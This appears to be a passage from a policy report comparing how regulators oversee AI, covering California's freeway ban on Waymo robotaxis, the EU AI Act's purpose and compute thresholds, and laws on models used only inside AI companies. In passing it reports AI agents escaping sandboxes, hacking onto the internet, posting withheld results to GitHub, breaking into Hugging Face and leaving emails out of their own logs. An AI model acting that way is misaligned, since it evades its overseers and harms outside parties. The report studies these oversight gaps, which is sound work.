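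The DMV issued its order on 11 November, six days after the Burlingame incursion. The order prohibits Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. Waymo paused driverless freeway rides the same day in all five areas that had them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It kept running its taxis on city streets and testing on freeways with people behind the wheel. The public did not learn of the order until 17 November (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

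The order has no end date. To have it lifted, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes on 19 November but was still working on the remedy the next day, according to a Reuters report published that day in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

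### Why California could enforce the limit

The new boundary is easy to draw on a map. A driverless Waymo taxi on a California freeway now breaches the order whatever its software was optimizing for, so an observer only has to confirm that the road is a freeway and that nobody is in the driver's seat.

Police and other road users can see a breach without the company's help, much as the office agent's mail gateway recorded emails that the agent had left out of its own log. They can also tell whose car it is, because each car has a number plate and a permit holder. By contrast, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face had evidence of the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own models. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) notes that Waymo owns all the potentially affected cars and knows which software each one runs, so an order to one company reaches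 the entire fleet. Waymo can also quickly change where its cars operate, which made a same-day withdrawal possible.

The DMV could bar the cars from freeways and let the rest of the service keep running. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists targeted limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather conditions among the agency's enforcement tools. A regulator that could only shut down a whole service might hesitate to act when nobody had been hurt, as in this case.

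The partial ban still puts pressure on Waymo. In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, called the ban firmer than regulators' earlier actions and said that losing freeways would hurt Waymo's airport business. Waymo also has to show that it has fixed the problem, so the DMV doesn't need to work out what went wrong in the software. But the DMV has authority only in California, so its order doesn't prevent Waymo from restarting the freeway rides it chose to pause in Arizona, Florida and Texas.

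### What the approved domain did not predict

The order came almost six months after the May incidents. The DMV said the order followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions, which evidently had not solved the problem. Waymo's record with school buses is another reason for the DMV to test the next remedy carefully. A software update from late 2025 was meant to make the cars stop for school buses flashing their red lights, but most of the violations happened after Waymo reported that the update was in place. Federal investigators are examining whether it worked.

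Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. If a car mishandled one construction closure in 1,000, an evaluator would need to watch it encounter about 3,000 closures to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. A company could drive 50,000 test miles and encounter far fewer closures than that.

Waymo's approved domain included freeways at all hours and speeds, and its published description did not exclude construction zones. The cars that drove into temporary closures were apparently still inside that domain, so the map did not indicate a problem. The DMV responded by making the domain smaller.

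The DMV could have approved a domain that excluded active construction zones, because its definition allows a domain to depend on road features. But a closure can appear overnight, and a car can stay out of it only if the company's map is up to date or the car recognises the cones and signs. According to NHTSA's report, the software in the spring incidents failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A car that fails to recognise a construction zone would also fail to detect that it had left its approved domain. Barring the cars from all freeways avoids this problem but also prohibits many trips that would have gone well.

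Local officials can close an area to driverless cars in an emergency. Under the 2026 rules, a company has two minutes after receiving an official's message to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The rules define an emergency as sudden and unexpected, so planned roadworks probably wouldn't qualify.

A broad ban could also make travel more dangerous if passengers switch to human drivers who crash more often. Waymo claims its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. But in January 2026 it said the human crash rates it used were benchmarks for surface streets, so the comparison is weak evidence about freeways.

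### Whether the permit limits optimization

The permit rules don't limit how hard the driving software optimizes. They set no maximum on the number of manoeuvres it may compare and no rule for how it should weigh a faster trip against a more cautious one. A speed limit comes closest, and it might have made Slade's ride less dangerous, but it restricts what the car may do, and the software can still search without limit among the manoeuvres that remain. Similarly, a smaller fleet would make fewer trips without changing how any of the cars drove.

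The list of changes that need the DMV's approval doesn't include driving style. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* (2026) mentions reports that Waymo had made its software more aggressive so that the cars would drive more confidently. If the reports are right, Waymo could apparently have made that change without amending its permit, whereas a new car model would have required an application. The DMV can still examine driving style indirectly, because the safety case must address the safety of the AI and the agency can request more information while it considers an application.

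An intensity limit might not have prevented the incursions. The priority NHTSA describes is a fault in how the software weighed one danger against another, and software that compared fewer options could have made the same mistake.

### Software agents have no equivalent map

A software agent's tasks lack the clear boundaries of a freeway, which the company, the regulator and the police would all draw in nearly the same place. One permission can cover both harmless and harmful uses, as with the office agent's email tool. A list of permitted websites is a little like a map, but it might well include GitHub, through which the agent in AISI's tests tried to submit malicious code.

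Agents also act on private servers, where no passer-by can film them. The companies and people whose systems an agent contacts are the closest equivalent to other road users. They may notice an intrusion, but they often can't tell who runs the agent. If agents had to identify their operator to every service they used, victims could report the operator, as they would report a car's number plate, but they still wouldn't know which tasks the operator was allowed to give the agent. A regulator could instead tie its rules to a product's intended purpose, as parts of the EU AI Act do. It would then have to establish what the product was for, which is harder than establishing that a car was on a freeway.

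## The EU AI Act: rules by purpose and rules by training compute

The European Union's AI Act sorts finished AI systems by their intended purpose, such as ranking job applicants, and sorts the general-purpose models behind many of these systems partly by training compute. This sorting determines who owes duties. Sorting by purpose resembles a scope limit and sorting by compute resembles an intensity limit, but neither is a cap, because a company that fulfils its duties can sell a system for almost any purpose and train a model with as much compute as it can afford.

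Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or model and puts it on the market. An organization that uses a system in its work is a deployer. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office, while national authorities supervise most systems.

The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. These are the main dates after that change.

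| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the first banned practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that make certain sexual images |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for a list of sensitive uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in certain regulated products |

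In December 2026 the Commission can therefore enforce the duties tied to training compute, but no provider yet has to follow the high-risk rules. Any account of how regulators will check a high-risk system's purpose is still a prediction from the legal text.

### How purpose and compute trigger duties

A system's intended purpose is largely what its provider declares it to be. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* gives the legal definition, "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", which includes the context and conditions of use. The provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation count as evidence of that purpose. The concept comes from EU product safety law, and CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* suggests that it may largely determine which companies have the heaviest duties under the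 Act.

A system can be high-risk because its purpose is on the list of sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, education, credit scoring and law enforcement, or because it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, use suitable training data, write technical documentation, build in logging and make human oversight possible before selling it.

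A provider can treat a system with a listed use as not high-risk if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk of harm. It has to document that assessment before selling the system, and authorities can ask to see it. For safety components, the 2026 amendments consider both purpose and effect. Software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A regulator can test whether a failure would be dangerous, regardless of the purpose the provider stated.

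Rules based on purpose are less useful for a general-purpose model, because its provider can't know everything customers will build with it. The Act instead imposes extra duties on models with "systemic risk", which mainly means models with "high impact capabilities". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

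This is only a presumption. A provider whose model is above the compute threshold can argue against the classification, as the European Commission's *Article 52* summary explains. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk on other grounds, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Providers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks. It is less clear how far these duties apply to models that a company never releases. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines this question.

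### What would turn either rule into a limit

The Act sets scope limits through a short list of banned practices. The two bans that took effect on 2 December 2026 concern AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks them by selling a system for that purpose, or by selling one that lacks reasonable safeguards when such images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of its design. An authority can investigate the second case by testing the product, so a provider can't escape the bans by declaring a harmless purpose. A deployer breaks the bans only by using a system to make such material on purpose, and that purpose is harder to establish from outside.

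To make purpose a limit more generally, lawmakers would have to forbid any use outside the declared purpose and require approval before a provider widened that purpose, as California does with a self-driving car's operational design domain. Someone would also have to block other uses as they happened, for example by checking each tool call. That could work for a program that reads X-rays. A general assistant would have to refuse much ordinary work unless its list of approved purposes was so long that it excluded almost nothing.

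To turn the 10²⁵ figure into a limit, lawmakers would have to prohibit larger training runs or require a licence for them. Even that would limit optimization only during training. Ansari points out in *Beyond Training* that the Act's threshold doesn't address inference, so a model on either side of it may work on a single task for a minute or a month. Limiting that effort would require a ceiling on tokens or operations for each task and someone other than the provider to count them.

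### Checking what a system is for

To learn a system's purpose, an auditor has to start with documents the provider wrote. For most sensitive uses, the provider also assesses its own compliance. According to the EU's amending regulation, biometric systems are the only Annex III use that currently involves outside assessment bodies.

Sales material counts towards the intended purpose, so outsiders can use it to check what a company says its system is for. If the documentation excludes hiring but salespeople demonstrate the product to personnel departments by ranking sample CVs, a customer or competitor could report the contradiction to a regulator without access to the system.

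Logs are the closest thing to a record of how people actually use a system. *Article 12*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risky situations and substantial modifications, and help providers and deployers monitor the system. The article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result.

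The article has no such list for hiring systems. If a provider logged every ranking but not the instructions the employer typed, an auditor couldn't tell whether the employer had asked the system to favour younger applicants. Zhao and colleagues point out more generally that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. It also doesn't require an independent record, so a system's own log could satisfy it even with omissions like those Dai and colleagues found in agents' records.

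Another weakness is that Article 12 ties the level of traceability to the intended purpose. Providers will design logs around the declared use, and a system with no high-risk purpose doesn't need these logs. The evidence is therefore most likely to be missing when someone uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose.

Suppose the firm asks its office agent, which the supplier sold for summarising and emailing documents, to rank 200 job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 25* summarises a rule under which a deployer becomes a system's provider if it changes the system's intended purpose and thereby makes it high-risk. The article's operative wording expressly includes general-purpose AI systems. Once the high-risk rules apply, the firm would probably have to provide documentation, logging and human oversight for software it didn't build.

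The supplier must normally help by providing technical documentation, describing known failures and giving access for testing. The 2026 amendments spell out this duty and allow fines for breaching it. But a supplier need not help if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the firm with all the provider's duties but little of the information it needs to fulfil them.

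Few outsiders would notice the change of use, because the applicants might see only a rejection letter and the supplier might not monitor its customers' requests. If someone complained, a national authority would supervise the firm. The AI Office would usually supervise the supplier if the supplier had also built the underlying model. A national authority that suspected the supplier of a breach would have to ask the AI Office to look into it, and the Office would have up to four months to decide whether to act. By comparison, California's DMV issued its freeway order six days after the incursion near Burlingame.

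The AI Office has strong powers over the systems it supervises. It can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff, order the company to preserve data and demand access to the system. If the company refuses, the office can impose a penalty for each day of delay, up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. It could therefore obtain a log that the company had hidden, but only if someone had kept one.

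Some high-risk systems will also be exempt from the rules for years. A provider that puts a system on the market before the rules for it apply can keep selling the same type and model without complying until it significantly changes the design. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Providers therefore have a reason to release systems before the deadline, and an auditor will have to decide which later updates were significant.

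### Checking how much compute training took

The provider also writes the first record of training compute. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. Developers plan large runs in advance, so the Commission can learn about a model before its training ends.

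Article 51 refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" in training. The Act's recitals, which explain its rules, count fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data as well as the main run. A provider can estimate the total from its chips, as a cloud company can for a customer, or from the design of a standard language model:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

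The factor is three times the one for processing a prompt because training also computes how to adjust each weight. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly below the threshold. Using 17 trillion tokens would take 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations and exceed the threshold.

Near the threshold, an honest mistake can put a model on the wrong side. If a provider assumed that its chips ran at 40% of peak speed and calculated 9 × 10²⁴ operations, but the true figure was 45%, the run took about 1.01 × 10²⁵. An auditor could compare the estimate based on chips and running time with the one based on parameters and tokens, since a large disagreement would suggest an error. But the provider supplies all four figures, so agreement wouldn't rule out a consistent set of false ones.

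When the Commission decides whether to designate a model, it may consider the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of the model's training in place of a FLOP count, according to the criteria reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. This indirect evidence could help, but each estimate can be inaccurate, and even a trusted power meter gives only a rough upper limit on compute.

Counting compute becomes harder when another company modifies the model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act doesn't specify who is then responsible. The law firm describes a test under which the modifier can become the provider of a "new" model if the modification uses a third as much compute as the original training. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, this would be 10²⁵ FLOP. The modifier would need to know the original figure, which the first provider may keep secret.

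Several smaller modifications could also escape this test. If three companies in turn each added 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to that model, each would stay below a third of the original training compute, but together they would add 90% of it. An auditor would have to compare the final model with the original to see how much it had changed, as with a reference policy that a developer keeps resetting.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has no longer had to rely on voluntary answers when it investigates providers. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it can request information and access to a model, require a provider to reduce risks, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market, and fine the provider up to 3% of global annual turnover. The AI Office still prefers technical discussions with providers and reserves these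 powers for cases where discussion isn't enough.

Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to assess compliance when the information it has received is insufficient. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for the source code, the weights, the infrastructure that runs the model and the same access as the provider's employees. This is white-box access in Charnock and colleagues' terms. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of the evaluation, so the provider can't study the tests and train the model to pass them.

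This access is better for finding out what a model can do than for checking its training compute. The AI Office can work out the model's size from the weights, but not how many tokens it was trained on. To check the FLOP estimate, it would need the provider's own records of the training run. It would also need to confirm that the model it evaluated was the one customers were using.

The Commission can hire outside experts for an evaluation, after considering their ownership, staff and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Hiring them this way would help the evaluation score well on Ghanem and Al-Bander's principal scale but not on their evidence scale, because the provider still controls most of the records.

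In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It needs initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. Training a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP wouldn't be enough, because that doesn't break the Act. Failing to notify the Commission would break it, but the Commission would still have to show the urgent risk.

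The European Commission may learn of an undeclared model from its scientific panel or from other companies. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) invites complaints from companies that build systems on someone else's model. These companies might notice missing documentation or an unexpectedly dangerous ability, but they would rarely know how much compute was used to train the model.

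### The dispute over compute thresholds

The main argument for a compute threshold is that a developer can estimate training compute from its plans, so a regulator can use it before anyone knows what the model can do. According to one of the Act's recitals (on artificialintelligenceact.eu), people may understand a model's full capabilities better only after its release. A regulator that relied entirely on capability tests might therefore identify a dangerous model too late.

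A high threshold also excludes most companies. Even with 10,000 chips, ten times as many as the cloud customer rented, a company would need about 29 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Few organizations can pay for such a run, so the AI Office can concentrate on a small group of providers, which is far easier than testing every small model for signs of danger.

Critics reply that training compute is the wrong thing to measure. Ansari summarises an argument by the AI researcher Sara Hooker that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute doesn't always mean more risk. Risk also depends on what people do with a model, so a small model used to design toxins could be more dangerous than a much larger one used to translate novels.

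The threshold also becomes less accurate as training methods improve. Ansari estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls roughly threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that required 10²⁵ FLOP when the Act entered into force in August 2024 would have required about 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years later. The Commission must amend the threshold when technical progress requires it. But the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can object within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.

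Pistillo and Villalobos, also summarised by Ansari, identify four ways to build a highly capable model while staying below a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand an existing model, or run the finished model with an unusually large amount of compute. A regulator could partly address the first three by counting the compute that went into the earlier models. Better accounting of training compute wouldn't solve the fourth, because the extra compute isn't part of training.

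Ansari suggests that a capability that normally needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model reasons for longer or makes many attempts at each problem. That would move the model from ten times above the EU threshold to ten times below it. These figures are illustrative rather than measured from a particular model. But OpenAI's agents were more likely to probe their sandbox when they had larger reasoning budgets, and a count of training compute wouldn't reflect that difference either.

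Some defenders of thresholds accept much of this. In Ansari's account, Pistillo and colleagues regard a threshold as a practical tool that regulators should combine with capability tests and monitoring after release. Erben and colleagues give the most detailed technical defence, with a method for defining, measuring and updating the EU threshold, but their method covers only training compute, and they leave the compute used to run a model as an open problem. Ansari concludes that thresholds are a useful first filter but not enough on their own to regulate AI.

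That is a fair description of what the Act does, but it is a better response to Hooker than to the fourth technique. If a harmless model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, its provider can contest the classification by doing some paperwork. If a dangerous model stays below the threshold, its provider may have no reason to notify anyone, so the Commission has to find the model some other way. The Commission can legally designate such a model, but it needs evidence of what the model can do at the highest effort customers can get from it. Capability tests with large token budgets would provide some of that evidence. A lower threshold would also catch more of these models, but it would lead to many more notifications.

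The exact threshold is hard to justify scientifically. A US executive order, since revoked, set its threshold for reporting duties at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU figure. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have been subject to the EU presumption but below the US threshold.

### Systems with no single purpose

Rules based on purpose do not require lawmakers to choose a compute threshold. The same language model can write a poem or reject a job application, and an error does far more harm in the second case. Lawmakers who regulate the use can apply strict rules to hiring software without burdening every program built on the same model. These rules also remain relevant when developers find ways to train models with less compute, because a wrongly rejected applicant suffers the same harm however much compute the system used.

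The approach works best when a product does one thing. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that the purpose and risk class of general-purpose and agentic systems can be harder to determine. An office agent might summarise a contract and, minutes later, compare job applicants with the same software. The user sets the purpose with each instruction, but the purpose declared by the provider does not change.

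A declared purpose also doesn't describe the means an agent may use. In the gym case, a regulator with a log proving that nobody had changed the agent's purpose would still have had no reason to expect the cancellation.

Supporters can reply that Article 25 moves the duties to whoever changes the purpose. This makes sense when a company deliberately turns a general assistant into a hiring product, because the company can plan for the change. It works less well for a manager who pastes 200 CVs into a chat window and may not realise that the law now treats the firm as a provider. Ansari cites Kontosis's criticism that the Act gives developers duties but leaves responsibility for harm during use largely unresolved. Ansari also cites Williams and colleagues, who would put duties on the original developers and offer voluntary guidance before directly regulating the companies that adapt their models.

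The test in the new image bans suggests that regulators could examine what a general system foreseeably and reproducibly does, as well as what its provider says it is for. They could give an assistant a set of CVs and see whether it ranks them, then check what safeguards or records come with the ranking. They would need a separate test for each sensitive use, and a refusal in a test wouldn't show that the system always refuses, but they could observe the behaviour for themselves.

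The rules for general-purpose models fill only part of this gap. An agent may have no declared high-risk purpose and run on a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Unless the Commission designates that model, neither the high-risk rules nor the systemic-risk duties apply, however long the agent works on a task. If the model were trained with more compute than that, its provider would have systemic-risk duties, but these concern large-scale harm, and a cancelled gym reservation is very unlikely to count as such.

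## Models used only inside the company that built them

Internal deployment is when an AI company lets its own staff use a model, which it can do without selling the model or disclosing that it exists. It can last a few months or a model's whole life. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, according to Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. By July 2026, Claude was writing over 80% of Anthropic's internal code, and the share of OpenAI's computing power used to write internal AI code had grown a hundredfold in six months (Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*).

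That month OpenAI disclosed that it had withdrawn an unreleased model from internal use. The model had ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub. OpenAI improved its safeguards and resumed using the model internally. No law required the withdrawal, and the public learned of the GitHub post at least ten weeks after it appeared.

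Customers reach a public model through an interface that limits what they can do and records their requests. Staff have much more freedom, as Kwon and Casper describe. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which companies train to comply with any request. They can connect a model to private code, let it start training runs or have it direct other models, and some can rewrite its system prompt, the standing instructions that shape its behaviour. An auditor's list of a model's permissions could therefore be out of date within a day.

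A public model comes in fixed versions because customers' software could break if it changed every day. Engineers can retrain an internal model every week and split it into variants for different teams, with no release date to prompt testing. Customers, journalists and researchers report problems with public models whether or not the developer cooperates. Outsiders usually notice nothing about an internal model until it affects one of them, as happened with Hugging Face.

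### How four laws treat internal use

In January 2026 Kwon and Casper compared the EU AI Act with California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA), a bill in the US Congress. They found three gaps. A law may not make clear whether it covers internal use. It may require checks at fixed times even though the model keeps changing. Regulators may also have no independent way to learn which internal models exist, what they can do or how staff use them. The table gives their comparison, with the status of each law or bill updated to December 2026.

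| Law | Status | Does it cover internal use? | When must the company reassess? | What does the regulator get? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Model duties enforceable since August 2026 | Disputed | When the company judges that a model has changed materially | A general safety framework and reports of serious incidents; detailed model reports only for models on the market |
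| SB 53 | In effect | Yes, but "extensive" use has no definition | Every quarter, plus a yearly review of its framework | Confidential risk summaries and incident reports |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect in 2027 | Yes, with the same undefined term, for models linked to New York | As under SB 53 | As under SB 53, plus a register of developers |
| AIREA | Not passed | Developers must supply material on request, but the ban on non-compliant deployment covers only release outside the company | No trigger for changes to a model | Code, training data and weights on request |

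The EU code of practice, which providers can sign to show how they comply with the Act, comes closest to tracking changes as they happen. Its triggers for updating a model report include giving a model more tools, which widens its scope, and letting it use more compute when it runs, which lets it optimize harder. But the provider decides whether a change is material. If a company reported only changes that raised a model's test score by at least 5%, it could make ten successive improvements of 4% each, raising the score by 48% in total, without reporting any of them.

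The third gap is clearest in AIREA. Under AIREA, the US Department of Energy could demand a developer's code and weights, but it would first have to know that the developer had a model worth examining. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could break this rule for years without detection unless an employee reported it or the company released the model. New York's register will identify the companies but not their internal models.

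Illinois has since passed SB 315, which from January 2028 will require outside audits of whether companies follow their own safety plans, but not of whether those plans are adequate. A Reuters explainer that CNA published in September 2026 found no general federal duty for developers to disclose dangerous behaviour they discover in testing.

### What outsiders learn now

The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Their published safety frameworks must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's own oversight (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). These developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A catastrophe here means a single event that kills more than 50 people or causes $1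 billion in damage.

The public doesn't see these summaries. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators dropped a requirement to publish risk assessments for internal models and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Transformer reports that one science adviser reviews the summaries and that the law sets no minimum content for them. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the summaries may become a formality, since companies must file them even when nothing has changed.

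Companies must also report serious incidents. California allows 15 days and New York will allow 72 hours, but both require a report within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU requires one "without undue delay". These deadlines apply only to events that meet the legal definition of an incident. California's legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm, which excludes many near misses. Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, concluded that the Hugging Face break-in seemingly wouldn't have qualified under any of the three state laws.

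Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the same break-in reportable under the EU Act but warns that future incidents may not be. An unclear case already arose in May 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a registry of software packages. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the Commission confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal report, and that the Act doesn't make entirely clear how serious an incident must be to require one.

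Employees can fill some of these gaps, because they see what happens between reports. SB 53 protects staff who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This may not cover an engineer who maintains the servers and notices strange traffic from a model, and legislators removed contractors from the protection. The law also requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates on how they have responded to a concern. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in the RAISE Act. The European Commission has opened a confidential channel for tech workers and can interview company staff during an investigation (AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026)).

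The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), published in November 2026, describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and public bodies verify the companies' claims. A year after the law passed, California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic. Kwon and Casper had already been more critical, concluding that SB 53 contains no mechanism for independent verification and that the state receives summaries without the underlying test data. As a result, nobody outside a company can confirm how many internal models it has, which tools they can use or whether their safeguards were switched on.

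More detailed disclosure would at least give an auditor something specific to check. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose that companies report on each internal model's capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. On 18 November a panel appointed by California's governor recommended cutting the reporting deadline to 48 hours and extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees (Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026)). It also recommended that developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, but none of these proposals is law yet.

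### Whether the EU AI Act covers unreleased models

The dispute depends partly on the difference between a model and a system, which combines a model with the software and tools that let it act. The Act applies to a provider that puts a system "into service", which includes supplying it for the provider's own use in the EU. For general-purpose models, the Act refers only to "placing on the market", so on a plain reading it does not cover an unreleased model. Its definition of these models also excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

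Pistillo, who works for the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that Recital 97 brings most of these models back within the Act's scope. If a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the recital treats the model as placed on the market. A model needs tools and data to do useful work, so almost any serious internal deployment would qualify. Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would be strange, because the Act would cover a company's weaker internal systems but exempt those built on its most capable models.

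*Are you a GPAI model provider*, from the law firm Weil, starts from the opposite default. It reads the same recital as generally exempting a model used only internally, provided that the model isn't essential to a product or service and doesn't affect individuals' rights. For a leading AI company, the two readings may not differ much in practice. A company would struggle to call a model inessential if it writes most of the code behind the company's products. Another law firm, Freshfields, also notes that the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include some internal use.

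The Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) covers models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. Pistillo thinks that using a model to build the next commercial model is product research, which doesn't qualify. Article 2(8) covers research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service, and it is the greater obstacle for the Commission because the break-ins of 2026 happened during tests. This exemption would look weaker for a model already in daily use elsewhere in the company. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident.

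A US company could also argue that it never put the model into service in the EU because only its staff in California used it. Pistillo considers two other ways EU law might still apply, one covering organizations in the EU that use a system and the other covering systems whose output is used there.

The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Act applies from the testing phase if a provider suffers a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market. But four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, say that current rules don't apply to research, testing or development (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*).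 Even on Regnier's reading, the Act would help mainly after a loss of control, and would give the Commission little basis for routine checks on a model that has caused no trouble.

A case may soon test these arguments. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents after the summer's incidents, but that the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. The requests to leading providers asked, among other things, whether their models run in environments the models can't break out of. On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as that month, though it might wait until January. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that the incidents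 could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

Even if that argument succeeded, regulators would still need evidence. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can tell regulators it has shut down the model and now uses another. Customers would notice if a public model disappeared, but to check such a claim about an internal model, the AI Office, which has about 125 staff for all its work, would have to get into the company's systems.

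### Rules that begin at release

The US government's early access to new models also depends on a planned release. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). That 30-day period doesn't apply to a model the company never plans to release. The framework may have wider terms, but The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

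Companies may soon keep more of their models internal. On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and both companies had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to reserve future leading models for internal use. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

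Anthropic's reply is right about oversight. Withholding a dangerous model protects the public from misuse by customers, but it also exempts the model from every rule that takes effect at release, so outsiders would know least about the models that most worried the company's staff.

### Who else would have the record

The records that exist outside the company vary from check to check and often depend on whether the company rents its chips from a cloud provider or owns its data centres.

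| Check | Who else could have a record if the company owns its data centre | What renting adds |
|---|---|---|
| Permission logs | Only outside services that an agent contacts | Almost nothing |
| Sandbox tests | A hired evaluator, the supplier of the test environment, or a victim | The cloud provider may see traffic leaving the site |
| Power meter | The electricity supplier | The data-centre operator's readings |
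| Token counts | Nobody | Nothing, if the provider rents out whole chips |
| Chip-hour accounts | Nobody, though the chip seller knows how many it delivered | The cloud provider's bills |
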